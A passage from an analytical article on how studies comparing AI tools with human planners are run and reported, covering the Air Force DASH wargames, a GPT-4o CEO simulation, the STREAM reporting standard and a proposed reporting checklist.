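Ohlund said in the interview that the organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Others were senior, and Ohlund called the group "a great mix" in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The participants had one hour for the problems, under stress that the organisers had created on purpose, and used unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally work with.

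DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence about experienced planners on familiar work. The result is still relevant to wartime planning, because the Air Force wants its battle managers to handle problems that cut across the services, and a real war would put them under stress.

The data preparation is harder to defend as realistic. The humans and the AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The company with the winning tool then standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Neither account gives the hours this took or the tool's score without it. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed.

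According to Breaking Defense, the humans often forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure, while the best AI tools retained all of it. If forgetting was the main problem, a searchable version of the cleaned-up tables might have helped the humans a lot. A third group with those tables but no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from planning and how much from looking things up.

The experiment also covered only one of the 13 steps that lead to a plan units can carry out. If AI tools handled all 13 steps and each had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 67% of plans would be free of mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which suggests that a viable plan still needed work.

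### Two ways to describe DASH-2

In DASH-2, an experiment the Air Force ran in July 2025, AI tools had to choose the best available weapon for a target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Ohlund gave a similar assessment in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

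| | Press release | Ohlund | General Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 10 seconds | 16 times faster | 8 seconds, against 16 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many | 30 times as many | 10, against 3 |
| Quality | On par with humans | Error rates like those of humans | Not all viable |

Going by General Claude's figures, the AI was 120 times faster, not 16, and produced about three times as many options, not 30. The three may have been describing different tools or different runs. Without a full report, a reader can't tell which figures come from the same tool and run.

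The statements about quality are compatible. If people and software both got 70% of their recommendations right, the software would be on par with people and 30% of its recommendations would still be wrong. But software that produces more recommendations takes more work to check, even at the same error rate. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were right, about 90 of the 300 would be wrong, whereas a crew that proposed three options would get about one wrong at the same rate. The tools ranked their recommendations, so an officer might read only the top few, and the error rate among those would be the most useful one to publish.

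Henley also reported that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The developers presumably worked this out after seeing which recommendations had failed. A fix that suits 20 known problems may help less with new ones, so the 90% is a forecast until someone tests the change on new problems.

The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Weather therefore deserved close attention in DASH-3, but the simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields manually. The squadron's commander told SIGNAL Media that they needed to incorporate weather correctly, while Ohlund told Henley that it wasn't a primary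 focus. A reader can't tell whether a DASH-3 plan that ignored cloud would have counted as viable.

The tools' scores of 70% in July and 97% in the autumn also can't be used to measure progress, because the tools were doing different jobs. The human scores may not be comparable either. If people in DASH-2 were right about 70% of the time, as "on par" would suggest for that one company's tool, the human score of 48% in DASH-3 was 22 points lower. Much of the AI's lead in DASH-3 could then reflect problems that were unusually hard for the humans.

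### What picking the best tool does

The 97% is the best AI tool's score, while the 48% is for the human participants as a group. Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result, for much the same reason that testing many measures produces false positives.

Suppose six tools are equally good, each with a 70% chance of producing a viable plan for any problem, and the organisers test each tool on 20 problems. A tool averages 14 viable plans, but it has a 10.7% chance of producing 17 or more, a score of at least 85%. The chance that at least one of the six does so is 1 − 0.893⁶, or 49%. The winner's score averages 16.5 out of 20, or about 82.5%, although no tool is better than 70%. On 20 new problems, the winner would average 70%.

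| True viability of all six tools | Best score, 20 problems each | Best score, 80 problems each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82.5% | 76% |
| 80% | 91% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% |

The bottom row applies to DASH-3. If the test had 20 problems, six tools that were each right 90% of the time would typically produce a best score of 97%. Picking the best of the six could therefore have added several points to the AI's score. It couldn't plausibly have produced a 97% score from tools no better than the humans, because a tool that was right 48% of the time would score 19 or more out of 20 only about once in 100,000 tests.

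Reporting only the best result would have helped the humans too. If six crews each had a true rate of 48% and the Air Force had reported only the best one, that crew's score on 20 problems would have averaged about 62%. A fair comparison sets best against best or average against average. Nobody outside the experiment can compare the averages, because if the best of six tools scored 97%, their average could be anywhere from 16% to 97%.

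A buyer can reasonably care most about the best tool, since that is the one it would buy. It should then choose the best tool on one set of problems and measure that tool's performance on another, as with the best human planner. If the flood agency invited six vendors to plan for its 40 floods, it could use 20 floods to choose a tool and the other 20 to measure it.

### What the result supports

Read fairly, DASH-3 is quite favourable to the AI. At least one tool, working from data its developers had prepared, proposed viable courses of action much faster and about twice as often as the human participants, who were solving unfamiliar problems under pressure. None of the statistical doubts seems large enough to remove a 49-point gap. The result is enough to reject the assumption that such software can't produce usable military options at all.

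The speed advantage is also solid, although the reported figures aren't quite consistent. Ohlund described the AI as up to 90% faster than the humans, who took 19 minutes. That would mean the AI took nearly two minutes, but he also said it needed less than one. Either time would matter in a battle, as long as checking the plans doesn't use up the time saved.

The Air Force could have made the result more useful with almost no extra work by publishing the counts, the definition of viability and all the tools' scores. DASH-3 used unclassified data at an unclassified site, so secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold them.

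### The 2026 experiments

The public accounts of later experiments give no comparable figures, so they do not confirm the result. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for three planning functions in an experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* gives no viability percentage for the AI or for a human baseline. In DefenseScoop's July article *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes".

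The most specific evidence from MASH is a remark by Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and completed five or six in that time with the tool. But the team had also had a week to practise, so the proper comparison would have been a second run without the tool. The operators also acted as expert evaluators, while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. Working this way helps developers improve a tool, but it makes the operators' judgments poor evidence of its quality, because people tend to like a product they helped to design.

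The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured in real time both baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore has the right kind of data, but the article includes none of it. Nobody has publicly repeated the DASH-3 result of 97% and 48%.

### A chief executive who led and lost

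Organisers can also pick the best humans, as they did in a 2024 contest between GPT-4o and people playing chief executives. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a Harvard Business Review article by Mudassir, Munir, Ansari and Zahra, describes the contest and is reprinted in The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024). Between February and July, 344 people ran a car company in a simulation of the US market. They were students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each round represented a year, and players had to raise the company's market value for as long as possible without being fired by a virtual board.

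The researchers then let GPT-4o play and compared it with the top two students and two executives from the 344 participants. GPT-4o led on nearly every measure. At one point, it was three rounds ahead of the best student on market share and profit. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. After a run of successes, GPT-4o had kept pushing for growth until a shock modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic hit demand and prices. The students had held less stock and avoided rigid contracts. The executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board dismissed them early too.

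Comparing an AI with the top two students is a demanding test, since their scores probably include some luck. But four people are a very small baseline, and none of the participants was a car executive, so the result is weak evidence about "human CEOs". The article also doesn't state how many games GPT-4o played. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) identifies Mudassir as the founder of the company that designed the game, and Zahra as a researcher there. They disclosed this in the article, which also promotes the kind of simulations their company sells.

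The headline depends on which measure is reported first. Suppose GPT-4o added $12 billion a year to the company's value and stayed in charge for six years, while a student added $9 billion a year and stayed for ten. GPT-4o would lead in each of the first six years, but the student would add more in total, $90 billion against $72 billion. Since the rules made survival part of the goal, "the AI grew faster and the students lasted longer" would have been a better summary than "mostly outperform". GPT-4o is long out of date, so the contest is now useful mainly as a lesson in choosing measures.

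### A reporting checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a requirement for full credit. For human graders, for example, the minimum includes reporting their qualifications and whether the grading was blind. Full credit also requires reporting the number of graders per answer, how they settled disagreements and a statistic for their agreement. The standard covers only how well developers report a test, so a bad test with a complete report could get full credit.

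It also has a sensible rule for secrets. A developer that can't publish a detail should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. A military staff could do the same with classified scenarios.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three leading models. The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. There were seven criteria that no report met. For instance, none included a sample question or stated what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. Reed and colleagues helped to write the standard, so they weren't neutral judges, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

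Reed and colleagues also show how much readers can miss when a report leaves out a human baseline. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the others. This comparison also needs care, because the humans had answered a harder version of the questions on one test.

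The November 2026 audit in *HumanVQA* found only one report with a time limit for its human baseline. It also found that 28 of the 49 reports with a baseline didn't give the number of people in it, although a score from three colleagues and a score from 300 strangers deserve very different amounts of trust. *HumanVQA* notes that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't check.

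They then measured the effect of a time limit. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question answered 66.9% correctly, while those who read the question first and had unlimited time to look answered 81.0% correctly. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group but only six beat the second. Reporting only that "13 of 20 models outperform humans" would be accurate but badly misleading, because it leaves out the time limit.

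The checklist below adapts these ideas to plans. The rows on graders, human participants, model versions and uncertainty follow STREAM. DASH-3 and the flood agency's test show the need for the added rows, which cover the scores of every system tested, critical failures and the handling of edited plans.

| What to report | In the public accounts of DASH-3 |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and what result would have counted against it | Not reported |
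| The AI's version and settings, and any preparation of its data | Preparation described; tool and hours not given |
| Every AI system tested, with its score | Best score only |
| Number of problems and plans, with an example of each | Types of problem; no counts or sample plans |
| Number of human planners, their experience and how they were chosen | Mixed experience; no number |
| The humans' time limit, briefing and tools | One hour; about 20 pages; unclassified data |
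| Number of raters, their qualifications and any stake in the result | Not reported |
| Whether rating was blind, and how often raters guessed the author | Not reported |
| Agreement between raters | Not reported |
| The scoring rule and the number of critical failures | "Viable and tactically valid", undefined |
| Averages for both sides, with confidence intervals | One percentage for each side; no intervals |
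| Attempts per problem, and any plans edited or dropped | Not reported |

A claim that leaves out several details may still be true, and a buyer can ask the vendor for them. The vendor can send counts, time limits and the scores of losing systems within minutes if somebody recorded them. If the vendor can't say who judged the plans, it probably has no result worth paying for.

The whole checklist needn't produce a long document. The flood agency could report the main result of its test like this:

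> Version 4 wrote two plans for each of 40 river-flood problems, with no human editing. We randomly chose 20 of our 60 senior planners, who each wrote four plans and had up to four hours per plan. Twelve outside experts, three per problem, scored the 160 plans without being told who wrote them. They attributed 65% of the AI's plans and 45% of the planners' plans to AI. The reliability of three raters' average score was 0.60. The AI averaged 4.0 out of 5 and the planners 3.8, a difference of 0.2 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), which met our margin. Twelve of the AI's plans and three of the planners' had a critical failure. This 11-percentage-point gap exceeded the five points we allowed, so version 4 failed the test.

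The vendor could truthfully advertise that its AI outscored senior planners by 0.2 points in a blind test. The agency should therefore require, as a condition of the test, that anyone who quotes the scores also reports the critical failures.
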